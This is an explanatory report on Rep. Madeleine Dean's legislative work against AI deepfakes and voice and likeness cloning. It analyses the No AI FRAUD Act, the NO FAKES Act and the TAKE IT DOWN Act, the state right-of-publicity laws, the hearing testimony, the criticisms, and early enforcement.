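# Madeleine Dean's legislation against AI deepfakes and voice and likeness cloning

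## Who Madeleine Dean is and why she wants a federal law on AI copies of people

Madeleine Dean is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Pennsylvania. Since January 2024 she and María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, have led three House bills on AI copies of real people, with Salazar as sponsor and Dean as the leading Democrat. The No AI FRAUD Act (2024) and the NO FAKES Act (2024, with new versions in 2025 and 2026) would give every person a federal right over copies of their voice and likeness (their recognizable appearance, such as the face). The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the only one of the three to become law, deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent.

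"Deepfake" is the everyday word for a realistic fake image, video or recording of somebody. Lawmakers tend to write "digital replica", meaning a realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The second term is broader because it also covers copies the person has agreed to, such as an actor's voice that a studio recreates with permission. The bills concern replicas that lack the person's permission.

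Dean was born in 1959 in Glenside, a suburb of Philadelphia. She began her career as a lawyer in Philadelphia, opened a three-woman firm in Glenside, and later taught writing and ethics at La Salle University for ten years. She won a seat in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives in 2012 and has sat in Congress since January 2019. In 2021 she was one of the House members who prosecuted Donald Trump's second impeachment.

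Bills that create rights in a voice or a face go to the House Judiciary Committee, where Dean had a seat when she and Salazar began. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), the record of a hearing in Los Angeles on February 2, 2024, lists her as a member of the full committee and its subcommittee on intellectual property. *Leader Jeffries Announces New Appointments to Committees for the 119th Congress* (2025), from the Office of Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries, records her appointment to the Appropriations Committee in January 2025. The Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean's *Rep Dean Committee* lists Appropriations and Foreign Affairs but not Judiciary, so she no longer has a vote in the committee that handles the NO FAKES Act.

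### Her reasons

The No AI FRAUD Act had vocal support from the music business, and the best-known example of the problem was "Heart on My Sleeve" (2023), a song that imitated the voices of the rapper Drake and the singer The Weeknd without their knowledge. But in a statement carried in Fox Business' *Bipartisan House bill on AI fraud aims to set safeguards* in January 2024, Dean emphasized that the bill "gives all Americans the tools to protect their digital personas" and would keep AI from serving "harassment, bullying, or abuse". The same article described a case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where a boy took girls' pictures from social media and used an AI website to make fake nudes, which then circulated among their classmates.

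Dean's press statements on the bills are only a few sentences long, but she said more at the Los Angeles hearing. She said she came to the subject as a legislator, a mother, a grandmother and an author who had published a book with one of her sons. She worried that convincing fakes would erode people's faith in real evidence. She was also concerned about sexual deepfakes of women and children, and about whether human creators could keep making a living. She said that one of the fake images of Taylor Swift then in the news had drawn 47 million views before it came down, and that nobody could quantify the harm it caused.

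Dean's exchange with the country singer Lainey Wilson gives the best idea of why she thinks copying a person is wrong. Wilson had come across a Facebook ad crediting weight-loss gummies for 70 pounds she had supposedly lost. Her team would get one such ad removed and another would appear, and people in her own crew asked her about the product. Dean, a former writing teacher, answered that "plagiarist" comes from a word for kidnapper and told Wilson that "in some ways some part of you was kidnapped." On this view, a copy takes something from a person even if it doesn't cost them money or harm their reputation. That partly explains why her bills create a property right instead of only punishing particular harms such as fraud.

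Dean spoke only briefly about free speech. She said the bill was not an attempt "to chill parody and satire" and that she wanted further conversations about how to protect the First Amendment, artists and the public together, but she did not say where the law should draw the line. She also did not answer the main objection raised that day, that the bill would let people sign away their own voices, though she sent written questions to the witness who had raised it.

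Dean's argument has changed little since then, much less than the text of the legislation. When the NO FAKES Act reached the House in September 2024, she discussed victims of deepfakes, human creativity and sexually explicit fakes, and called for support for innovation alongside "the privacy, safety, and dignity of all Americans", in a statement included in the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Salazar Introduces the NO FAKES Act* (2024). Dean joined again when Salazar reintroduced the bill in April 2025, according to the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Congresswoman Salazar Introduces the NO FAKES Act* (2025). The statement from the Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean on the May 2026 version repeats the 2024 wording almost sentence for sentence.

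### The gap in existing law

That argument depends on Dean and Salazar's January 2024 claim, reported by MeriTalk, that current law has wide gaps in how it covers AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. The claim is mostly right, but the gaps are wider for some people than for others.

The law closest to the problem is the right of publicity, a right under state law to control the use, usually commercial, of one's name, image or voice. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1953, and a majority of states now recognize the right in some form. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that protection varies greatly between states. Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina have no such right. Indiana protects even gestures and mannerisms, while an Arizona statute protects soldiers. California's version is broad enough to let the game-show presenter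 Vanna White bring a claim against Samsung over a robot in a long gown turning letters on a set. After death, the right lasts 20 years in Virginia, 100 years in Indiana, and in Tennessee for as long as someone keeps exploiting it.

For the people Dean talks about most, a more important limit is that many of these laws cover only commercial uses, such as advertising and merchandise. They do not apply to a teenager who shares a fake nude of a classmate without selling it. An older privacy claim, "false light", may help because it covers highly offensive falsehoods spread about a person. The Copyright Office thought it well suited to deepfake pornography, but some states do not recognize it, including New York, Texas and Salazar's home state of Florida.

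Jennifer Rothman, a University of Pennsylvania law professor and the witness Dean sent her questions to, thinks the state laws offer more protection. She told the subcommittee that Drake, The Weeknd, Tom Hanks (whose image had appeared in a fake advertisement for a dental plan) and the New Jersey teenagers all had claims that would probably succeed. She may well be right about each of them, but a good claim in New Jersey doesn't help a girl in a state with no right of publicity, or with one that covers only advertising.

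Existing federal law applies nationwide but was written for other purposes. Copyright protects works, such as a song or a recording of it, but not a person's voice or face, so copying only the voice or face infringes no copyright. "Heart on My Sleeve," which imitated Drake's voice, drew over 15 million views on social media and 600,000 listens on Spotify. Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, told the House Judiciary Committee that the song was taken down because it contained a sample of an earlier recording, and that Drake would not have had that recourse without the sample. Rothman correctly objected that Drake also had federal claims for trademark infringement and false endorsement, but Drake has a trademark in his name, and such claims require a commercial use that is likely to confuse consumers. The Copyright Office doubted that many individuals could prove this, and one trademark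 association told it that AI-made "revenge porn" would probably not be covered by the trademark statute at all.

The sample made such a difference because copyright law provides a fast procedure, called notice and takedown, that involves no judge unless somebody sues. The owner sends the online service a complaint that identifies the work and the offending copy and meets certain formal requirements. Services cooperate because they would otherwise risk liability. A service that removes the copy promptly and satisfies the law's other conditions has a safe harbor, meaning it owes the owner no damages for what its user posted. The user may formally contest the removal with a counter-notice. The service must then restore the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the owner has gone to court in the meantime.

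When Rothman told a platform that someone was impersonating her, nothing happened, but when she complained that someone was using a picture whose copyright she held, it came down immediately. Copyright complaints also have limits. Both she and Mason compared them to a game of Whack-a-Mole, and Mason added that independent artists often lack the staff to keep sending notices.

Platforms can ignore the first kind of complaint with little legal risk because of Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online services from most liability for what users post. It has an exception for intellectual property law, which is why platforms take copyright complaints seriously. Courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity falls within the exception. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 2007 that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. The appeals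 court that covers Pennsylvania disagreed in 2021 and let a Philadelphia newscaster pursue a publicity claim against Facebook. Rothman testified that the split has given platforms a defense in cases that plaintiffs would otherwise have won. The Copyright Office wants Section 230 not to apply to digital replicas at all because, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024), many of the people who spread them are anonymous or out of reach, which leaves the platform as the only party a victim can find.

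### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the case for leaving it to the states

State legislators introduced 37 bills on deepfakes in 2023 and passed six, which dealt with pornography and politics. Louisiana has since protected living professional performers against replicas that replace them in scripted productions, and New York has a similar rule for dead performers. Tennessee passed a broader law, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act. Governor Bill Lee announced it on the day Dean and Salazar introduced the No AI FRAUD Act, and he signed it in March 2024.

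Tennessee's ELVIS Act expanded a right of publicity statute that had been aimed at advertising. The statute now protects a person's voice, including a simulated voice, and covers any unauthorized publishing, performing, distributing or transmitting. The person whose voice or likeness is used can sue, and so can a record company that has a singer under an exclusive contract. The act also makes suppliers of cloning tools liable if a tool's primary purpose or function is to produce an individual's voice or likeness without permission. An ordinary audio editor presumably is not covered. A general voice model that can imitate anyone from a short recording is a harder case, since its maker can point to many customers who clone only their own voices.

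A state law, however well drafted, cannot settle the meaning of Section 230. A singer with a valid claim under the ELVIS Act may still lose to a platform if the court reads Section 230's intellectual property exception to cover only federal rights. A federal intellectual property right would fall within the exception on either reading, which is the strongest practical reason for Dean's proposal. Congress could also protect people in states that have no right of publicity and people who do not live in any state. Rothman conceded that Drake's being Canadian might be an obstacle under state laws that cover only state residents.

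Another common argument for a federal law, that artists must now enforce these rights state by state, is weaker than it sounds. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican and an original sponsor of the No AI FRAUD Act, suggested this at the hearing. Rothman replied that someone who wins in California collects damages there and has no need to sue again in the other states.

Rothman also made the fullest case at the hearing for relying on existing law. She argued that state courts have worked on these rights for more than a century, so the bar for new law should be high, and that a careless federal law could leave people worse off than none. Her main example was a hypothetical in which Taylor Swift's first record label had acquired permanent rights to her voice and likeness when she was young. Under the No AI FRAUD Act as Rothman read it, the label could release new songs in an artificial Swift voice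 and sue the real Swift for recording her own. Rothman wanted singers to be able to license particular uses but never to sell the right itself. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, answered that a person who cannot sell a thing does not really own it. Dean's kidnapping comparison fits Rothman's position better, since it treats voice and likeness as part of a person, and it would be odd to sell part of oneself.

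Christopher Mohr, president of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, was wary for a different reason. He said a single right over identity lumps together harms that have little in common, several of which, such as false celebrity endorsements, already have remedies. He also argued that courts would treat such a right as a regulation of speech, so Congress should tailor each law to a specific harm. He made an exception for sexually explicit deepfakes, because he thought existing federal law on them was ambiguous at best, and said Congress "can and should act".

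Neither witness was defending state authority for its own sake. Rothman saw room for a federal law that barred people from selling their identities, and she blamed Section 230, a federal statute, for much of the trouble with platforms. Their objections are stronger against a broad right that mainly helps celebrities, who already have lawyers, trademarks and winning claims, than against a remedy for a schoolgirl in a state with no applicable law. The schoolgirl is closer to the person Dean says she has in mind.

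The Copyright Office agreed with Dean that the country needs a new federal law, and with Rothman that nobody should be able to assign the right outright. It also advised Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed, and not to displace state laws entirely. This would leave much of the variation between states in place, whereas Rep. María Elvira Salazar's office had presented the NO FAKES Act as a nationwide solution to "a patchwork of state laws".

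## The No AI FRAUD Act of January 2024

Salazar introduced H.R. 6943, the No Artificial Intelligence Fake Replicas And Unauthorized Duplications Act, on January 10, 2024. The other original sponsors were Dean, Nathaniel Moran, Joe Morelle and Rob Wittman. The bill is short, and most of the dispute about it concerns a few phrases. AGORA's *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024), part of an online archive of AI legislation, contains the full text.

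The bill opens with six findings. Four describe incidents: "Heart on My Sleeve", the fake Tom Hanks advertisement, the fake nudes of schoolgirls in Westfield, and "Demo #5: nostalgia", a song that imitated Justin Bieber, Daddy Yankee and Bad Bunny and reportedly drew 22 million views on TikTok. The other two are statistics. Researchers had reported more than 100,000 computer-made fake nudes of women by October 2020, and about 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that altered videos cause confusion about current issues. All four incidents involved AI, but the clauses that create liability do not require its use.

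### A right that people can sell and inherit

Under the bill, everyone, living or dead, has a property right in their likeness and voice. The right is "freely transferable and descendible", so its holder can sell all or part of it or leave it in a will. Heirs receive the right even if the person never made money from it.

After death the right lasts ten years, and what happens next is unclear. The bill ends the right when everyone who holds it has died, or when the holders are shown to have made no commercial use of the voice or likeness for two years after the ten-year period. IPWatchdog's *No AI FRAUD Act Would Create IP Rights* (2024) interpreted this to mean that the right continues past the tenth year until one of these events occurs. Rothman (2024), in *House’s Draft AI Bill Risks Loss of Control over Our Own Voices*, found it unclear whether the right could then last forever. If it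 can, a dead singer's family would keep the right as long as they kept selling his image, but could lose it after twelve years if they chose not to. If a company bought the right, only non-use would end it, because a company cannot die.

Rothman objected that this rewards people for commercializing the dead. In her written testimony, *Statement of Jennifer E. Rothman* (2024), she added that estate taxes can already push families to do so, which the comedian Robin Williams and his lawyer had tried to prevent.

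The bill also sets conditions for licensing a person's replica for a new performance in an advertisement or creative work. The agreement is valid if the person had a lawyer, the agreement was in writing, and the person was at least 18 or a court approved the deal. It is also valid if a collective bargaining agreement governs its terms. Commentators misread this clause. Brown (2024), in *AI Fraud Act Could Outlaw Parodies, Political Cartoons, and More* for the libertarian magazine Reason, thought every deal needed both a lawyer and a union agreement, while Rothman thought an adult could do without the lawyer.

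Neither of them mentioned a possibly bigger problem, that the conditions may not cover an outright sale of the right. They apply to agreements "authorizing the use" of a replica for a new performance, and a sale is arguably a different kind of contract. If a court took that view, a singer could sell all rights to her voice without a lawyer, even though she would need one to license it for a single song.

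### Liability and damages

The bill makes three kinds of conduct unlawful when the holder of the right has not consented:

| Conduct | Must the defendant know there was no permission? | Statutory damages |
|---|---|---|
| Offering the public a "personalized cloning service" | No | $50,000 per violation |
| Publishing or distributing a replica | Yes | $5,000 per violation |
| Materially helping someone do either | Yes | No separate sum |

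The bill defines a cloning service as a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce replicas of "particular, identified individuals". This covers an app that sells an imitation of Drake's voice but not an audio editor. Tennessee's ELVIS Act makes a similar distinction. The bill does not define "violation", so a service that imitates forty singers might owe $50,000 in total or $50,000 for each singer.

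Statutory damages are sums fixed by law that a winning plaintiff can collect without proving the size of the loss. A plaintiff who can prove a larger loss may claim more, but how much more is unclear. For a published replica, the defendant owes the greater of $5,000 and the actual damages, "plus any profits from the unauthorized use" not already included in the actual damages.

Suppose an uploader earns $12,000 from a cloned song, has $3,000 of expenses, and causes the singer $2,000 of actual damage. The profit is $9,000, and for one violation the clause allows two totals:

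- If the profit belongs with the actual damages, the court compares $5,000 with $2,000 + $9,000 and awards **$11,000**.
- If the court first picks the larger of $5,000 and $2,000 and then adds the profit, it awards $5,000 + $9,000, or **$14,000**.

The comma before "plus" supports the higher figure, but the rule against double counting supports the lower one because it ties the profits to the actual damages. The singer has to prove only the $12,000 of revenue, and the uploader has to prove the expenses, so an uploader without receipts would owe $3,000 more on either reading. The court can add punitive damages and the singer's legal fees. Rothman read the clause as giving no fees to an uploader who wins.

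The person copied can sue, and so can anyone who has bought or exclusively licensed the rights to that person's voice or likeness. A record label can also sue over a fake of a musician, without owning any rights to the voice, if it has an exclusive recording contract with the musician or an exclusive license to distribute the musician's recordings. Film studios have no equivalent right for actors. A disclaimer is no defense, even if it says that a song is AI-generated and not really by Drake.

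The bill would leave state laws in force alongside the new right. Rothman thought this would add to the confusion over conflicting claims to one person's identity. Keeping the state laws is also in tension with Mason's complaint at the February hearing about a patchwork of them.

The bill also counts as intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not use that section's immunity against claims under the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in a January 2024 post that performers could then sue anyone who hosts AI-generated content, and that services would filter aggressively or refuse user uploads. That overstates the risk, because a platform is not liable for publishing a clip it does not know is unauthorized. After a complaint arrives, however, the platform can hardly claim not to know. The bill contains no safe harbor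 and no counter-notice, so a cautious platform would remove the clip. Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, told senators in April 2024 that she expected the same result from a similar Senate draft (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2024).

### Who backed the bill

Most of the organized support came from the music industry. BroadwayWorld's *Human Artistry Campaign Endorses Landmark No AI Fraud Act* (2024) included statements from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, and from associations of independent labels and music publishers. The Recording Academy and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. Lucian Grainge, head of Universal Music Group, said his company "strongly supports" it, according to MeriTalk.

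The Human Artistry Campaign, for which Lainey Wilson testified, claimed more than 170 member organizations in 30 countries. On the morning of the hearing, it ran an advertisement in USA Today with the names of hundreds of artists and actors. Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign* reports that the RIAA, the record labels' trade group, and the National Music Publishers' Association formed the campaign in 2023.

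Labels had the most to gain, since they could sue in their own name and buy the right itself. Richard James Burgess, who led the independent labels' association, was fairly open about this interest, saying that artists build their brands together with their labels and that copyright exists to reward "risk-takers". Publishers got no right to sue under the bill but would presumably benefit if fewer fake songs competed with the ones they own.

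The bill would protect SAG-AFTRA's members against people who had signed no contract with the union. Its license clause would also strengthen the union's role by letting union-negotiated terms take the place of a performer's own lawyer. In its summary, SAG-AFTRA said the bill ensured that individuals had the exclusive right to authorize replicas, but did not mention that they could sell that right.

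The Motion Picture Association (2024), which represents film studios, shared performers' concerns but did not endorse the bill. It asked for protection for replicas that the First Amendment covers. Its members had recently agreed terms on replicas with SAG-AFTRA, and they make films about real people, so a broad new right offered them little and could harm them considerably. Christopher Mohr's software trade group took no position.

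### Parody, impressions and political cartoons

Dean told ABC News that the bill was meant for "the MOST harmful kinds of AI deepfakes" (Sarnoff, 2024, *Taylor Swift and No AI Fraud Act*), but its definitions are much wider. A "digital depiction" is any "replica, imitation, or approximation" of someone's likeness made or altered, even partly, with digital technology, including ordinary software. The image does not have to be realistic or able to fool anyone, and the face does not have to be recognizable if a caption identifies the person.

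Brown's examples included a *Saturday Night Live* skit about Donald Trump, a celebrity's appearance in *South Park*, and an impression of Joe Biden that someone records on a phone and posts. She was right that the bill's text covers all of them. Its definition of voice includes imitations in a recording, and a phone recording is digital. The bill doesn't cover an impression in a comedy club or a pen-and-ink cartoon unless someone records the act or scans the drawing.

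Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, went further, arguing in *Worst for Innovation* that the bill attached liability to every resized photograph and filtered Instagram post that shows a face. The argument is stronger than it sounds, because the bill's voice definition is limited to things the person "did not actually perform" and its image definition has no such limit. Still, a court might well decide that a genuine photograph is not a "replica".

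Other criticisms do not match the bill's text. EFF joked that the iPhone would count as a cloning service, but copying particular, identified people is not a phone's primary purpose. In a joint letter on February 1, 2024, the ACLU (2024), EFF and five other groups wrote that the bill imposed strict liability, which applies regardless of what the person knew, and that a meme could bring a penalty of up to $50,000. For a published image, the penalty is $5,000 or proven losses, and the publisher has to know that the image was unauthorized. Still, the knowledge requirement does little to protect satirists, who know that their subjects did not approve the image.

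Satirists would therefore have to rely on the bill's two defenses. One is the First Amendment, which courts are to weigh against the property interest in the voice or likeness. They may consider whether the use is commercial, whether the person is "necessary for and relevant to" the work's main expressive purpose, and whether the use competes with the rights holder's work or reduces its value.

In easy cases this test seems to give sensible answers. A skit about Trump has to depict him and doesn't compete with his work, while a cloned Drake song sold as a new single competes directly with Drake. A docudrama about a president that briefly shows a real aide is harder, because the film could probably do without the aide. Rothman objected that the First Amendment has never required speakers to show that they need to use someone's identity. Another clause provides that nothing in the bill changes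 how courts apply the First Amendment, and Congress could not narrow the amendment's protection by statute in any case. A judge could therefore disregard the factors where they protect too little speech, but the defendant would first have to litigate the case far enough to get that ruling.

Ramsey therefore preferred the Senate draft, which listed exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody, among other uses. A judge can use a list to dismiss a weak claim early, but nobody can predict the result of a balancing test until a court rules. The ACLU added in its letter that the bill put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since the government normally has to prove that speech is unprotected.

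The other defense is that the harm is "negligible". Harm includes financial or physical injury, a higher risk of either, severe emotional distress, and a likelihood of deceiving the public or a court. A disclaimer might help here, since a clearly labeled parody is less likely to deceive. Courts must also weigh the harm against other considerations, such as whether the work is transformative (turns the likeness into something new) or is protected commentary on a public matter.

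Sexually explicit and intimate images automatically count as harm. That rule is right for the Westfield pictures, but Brown pointed out that it also covers crude political jokes, such as images of Trump and Vladimir Putin in bed together. The maker of such an image could rely only on the First Amendment defense.

Most parodists would probably win if sued, but many would take the work down instead. Losing would mean paying at least $5,000 plus the other side's legal fees, and they apparently could not recover their own fees even if they won.

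### Selling one's own voice

Of the objections to the bill, the House subcommittee gave the most attention on February 2, 2024 to Rothman's, that people could lose this right if they were able to sell it. She feared for young performers with little bargaining power and for ordinary people who accept online terms of service without reading them. Wilson, who testified in support of the bill, gave some of the best evidence for this concern. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, asked her whether the companies that first signed her had wanted her to sign away many things, and she said, "Oh, for sure."

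Rothman's Taylor Swift hypothetical is only partly right. A label that owned Swift's voice could release artificial songs in it. The label would have a harder time suing over Swift's own recordings, because a voice replica must include something the person did not perform. It could more easily sue over her music videos, because the image definition has no such limit. The worry about terms of service also depends on the gap in the license clause. A click-through license for new performances would be invalid because the user had no lawyer, but a click-through sale of the whole right might be valid.

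Ramsey agreed that Congress should limit transfers and warned that a company with control over someone's identity could authorize sexually explicit images of them. The ACLU predicted in its letter that labels and studios would try to buy the right as early as possible in a career.

Mason replied that the bill required lawyers and that artists and their families should be free to make business arrangements. But Issa said a living artist should never be prevented from future work. Hank Johnson, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that transfers would become as common in the small print as arbitration clauses. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, suggested that selling an identity blurs the line between a person and a product. Moran defended the freedom to contract but offered to work with Rothman on the wording. *House Subcommittee Sends Follow-Up Questions After AI Hearing* (Rothman,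 2024) summarizes Dean's written questions to Rothman, which concerned gaps in state law and Section 230, not transfers.

Rothman's argument was stronger, partly because the bill did not need transfers to work. It already let labels sue over fakes of their artists without owning the artists' voices, and Rothman accepted that a label could have a right to enforce particular AI recordings during a contract. In *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights*, Rothman (2024) was optimistic that members would revise the bill.

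The House sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Salazar introduced it. LegiScan's *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) shows no later action, although the bill gathered ten sponsors, six of them Democrats. It died in committee when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. By then Salazar and Dean had moved on to the narrower NO FAKES Act. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the 2026 version of that act as creating a "licensable" right.

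## The TAKE IT DOWN Act, from 2024 bill to enforcement in 2026

While the No AI FRAUD Act sat in committee, Salazar and Dean took up a narrower bill on non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a person, real or computer-made, published without that person's consent. Even Christopher Mohr had wanted Congress to act on sexually explicit deepfakes.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate in June 2024, with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, as co-leader. In July, Salazar, Dean and others introduced a matching House bill, H.R. 8989. The Senate passed Cruz's bill that December by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote as long as no senator objects. The bill lapsed because the House did not pass it before that Congress ended.

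Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again on February 13. The House approved it on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19. Teenagers Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani had campaigned for it. Berry was 14 when a boy at her school made deepfakes of her, and Mani was one of the Westfield students.

Trump signed the Senate version, Cruz's S. 146. Salazar sponsored the House companion, H.R. 633, and Dean was again the leading Democrat on it. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, was one of four other members who introduced it with them. According to the Problem Solvers Caucus (2025), a group of House members from both parties, Dingell and Salazar brought the bill to the caucus for its endorsement. The companion went through the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Dean had no seat.

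Dean's statements on the Act are mostly about getting images taken down. After the first Senate vote, she said Congress must "ensure these images are removed from the Internet", as quoted in WLRN's *Miami congresswoman champions bill to protect victims of 'deepfake revenge porn'*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the 2025 bill, *Sens. Cruz, Klobuchar, Reps. Salazar, Dean Continue Fight*, she said victims deserved protection whether the attacker used "deepfake technology or a simple camera". After the House vote, she said a deepfake takes minutes to make but does lasting harm to victims, "often girls and women". Salazar talked more about punishment and promised jail time for people who exploit children.

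At the signing, Dean called the law "a monumental step" in a statement included in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Officially Signed into Law by President Trump* (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, 2025). She shared the credit with Salazar, Dingell, Cruz, Klobuchar, the first lady and Trump.

### The crime of publishing intimate images

The first half of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a federal crime to use an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person. The law covers both real images and "digital forgeries". A forgery is an intimate image that was made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The law does not cover cloned voices. The criminal provision, at least, also excludes obvious fakes, whereas the No AI FRAUD Act covered any "approximation" of a person.

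When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove more than publication:

- For a forgery, the person did not consent to its publication. For a real image, the publisher knew or should have known that the person reasonably expected privacy.
- The person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

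When the victim is under 18, prosecutors instead have to prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Posing for a picture willingly, or sending it to another person, does not count as consent to its publication.

These elements protect the crude political jokes that Brown worried the No AI FRAUD Act would cover. A cartoon of Trump and Putin in bed is not a forgery because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. If the picture looked real, prosecutors would still have to prove that it was not a matter of public concern.

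The law also exempts police and intelligence work, people who publish images of themselves, and good-faith disclosures for court cases, medicine or education. A friend may pass on an image to help the victim, and someone who receives an unwanted image may show it to others to get support. Child pornography is exempt only because other federal laws already cover it.

Courts can impose a fine, a prison term or both. The maximum terms depend on the victim's age and, for threats, on whether the image is real:

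| Offense | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A court must also order anyone convicted of publishing to pay restitution and to forfeit the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime.

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a legal critique on Eric Goldman's blog, says the law also criminalizes creating such images, but the text covers only publishing them and threatening to publish them. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate and shows it around on his phone may therefore not have committed this crime, though he probably has if he posts it. Federal prosecutors also rarely charge minors. The second half of the law may well matter more for girls like the Westfield students.

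### From report to removal in 48 hours

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal ban took effect at once, but that Congress gave platforms a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' own material have had to remove intimate images on request. The duty also applies to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. It does not apply to broadband providers, email, or sites such as film streaming services that mostly offer material they choose themselves.

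Take a 15-year-old who finds a fake nude of herself on a social media app:

1. She looks up the app's removal procedure, which the company must explain in plain language and display conspicuously. She can file the request herself or authorize someone, such as a parent, to do it.
2. The written request needs a signature, contact details and enough information to locate the image. It also needs a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information. She doesn't need a lawyer or a police report, and she doesn't have to own the copyright.
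3. If the company receives a valid request at 9 a.m. on Monday, it must remove the image as soon as possible and by 9 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest. By then it must also have made reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of.
4. If the image is still up on Wednesday, she can report the company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, as FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises. The agency can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

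This is a big improvement on Rothman's experience, when she complained about an impersonator and got no response. But the girl has to file a separate request with every other platform that carries the image, and a cropped or edited version may not count as identical. The law also does not require platforms to use digital fingerprints, codes computed from a file that let a service recognize the same material when someone uploads it again. If a platform ignores her, she depends on the FTC, because the Act gives her no right to sue.

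### False reports, encryption and selective enforcement

Most of the criticism concerns the Act's removal requirement. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026), which links to a post by EFF, reports that free-speech advocates warned the 48-hour limit could lead to misuse and censorship. The statute's incentives support this concern. A platform risks a large penalty for wrongly keeping an image up, but is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith if the circumstances made its publication appear unlawful. The Act sets no penalty for a false report and, unlike copyright law, gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice process.

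Eric Goldman's blog adds, apparently correctly, that the removal duty may cover more material than the crime does. A person can have an image removed by showing only that it is an intimate image of them and that they did not consent to its publication. The public-concern test and the exceptions for medicine, education and court cases apply only to the crime. It could be legal for a newspaper to publish a photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners, but a social media company might still have to delete it if one of the prisoners asked. It is also unclear whether the removal duty covers obvious fakes, which are not a crime to publish.

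The danger to ordinary political speech seems smaller than the critics feared. The law covers only intimate images, so a politician has no valid claim against a clip that merely makes him look foolish. A moderator can tell in seconds whether an image is intimate, but consent is much harder to judge. Adult performers are probably the most exposed to false reports, because their lawful work looks no different from the material the law targets.

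The Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, raised the problem of encrypted services, whose operators cannot read what users send. The Act excludes email but does not mention encrypted messaging, and its definition of a covered platform includes forums for "messages". The operator of a private messaging app could argue that the app is not a forum, or that the operator cannot reasonably remove what it cannot see. The FTC might accept either argument, but the Act does not require it to.

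Some criticism came from victims' advocates. In November 2024, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works with victims of image abuse, signed a letter with Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children urging Congress to pass the bill. By the time the House voted, the group still welcomed the new criminal offense but had serious reservations about the removal rule. It expected many false reports, and it feared that platforms close to the administration would ignore victims because those platforms did not expect the FTC to pursue them. Trump had given critics some reason to worry about selective enforcement. In his March 2025 address to Congress, he said he looked forward to signing the bill and would use it for himself too, claiming that nobody was treated worse online.

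The sponsors replied that the bill was narrow. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* cites the requirement that the publisher act knowingly and the "reasonable person" test for forgeries. That is a good defense of the criminal provision, but it does not answer the objection to the removal rule, under which a platform takes an image down before anyone has proved a violation. The sponsors' better argument is about speed: victims struggle to get images removed, lawsuits are slow and expensive, and it is often unclear who posted the image. A procedure that restored an image whenever the uploader objected would hurt the people the law is meant to help. Still, Congress could have punished knowingly false reports without delaying honest ones.

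Technology companies were much more supportive of this bill than of the No AI FRAUD Act. Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Snap and X were among more than 120 organizations that supported it. One likely reason is that it exposes them to enforcement by a single federal agency rather than to lawsuits from anyone whose face appears online.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first conviction came on April 7, 2026, when James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. He targeted at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He made a pornographic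 video that showed one woman with her father and sent it to her co-workers, and he threatened to circulate images of other women unless their mothers sent him nude photos. He also used the faces of boys from his community in sexual videos.

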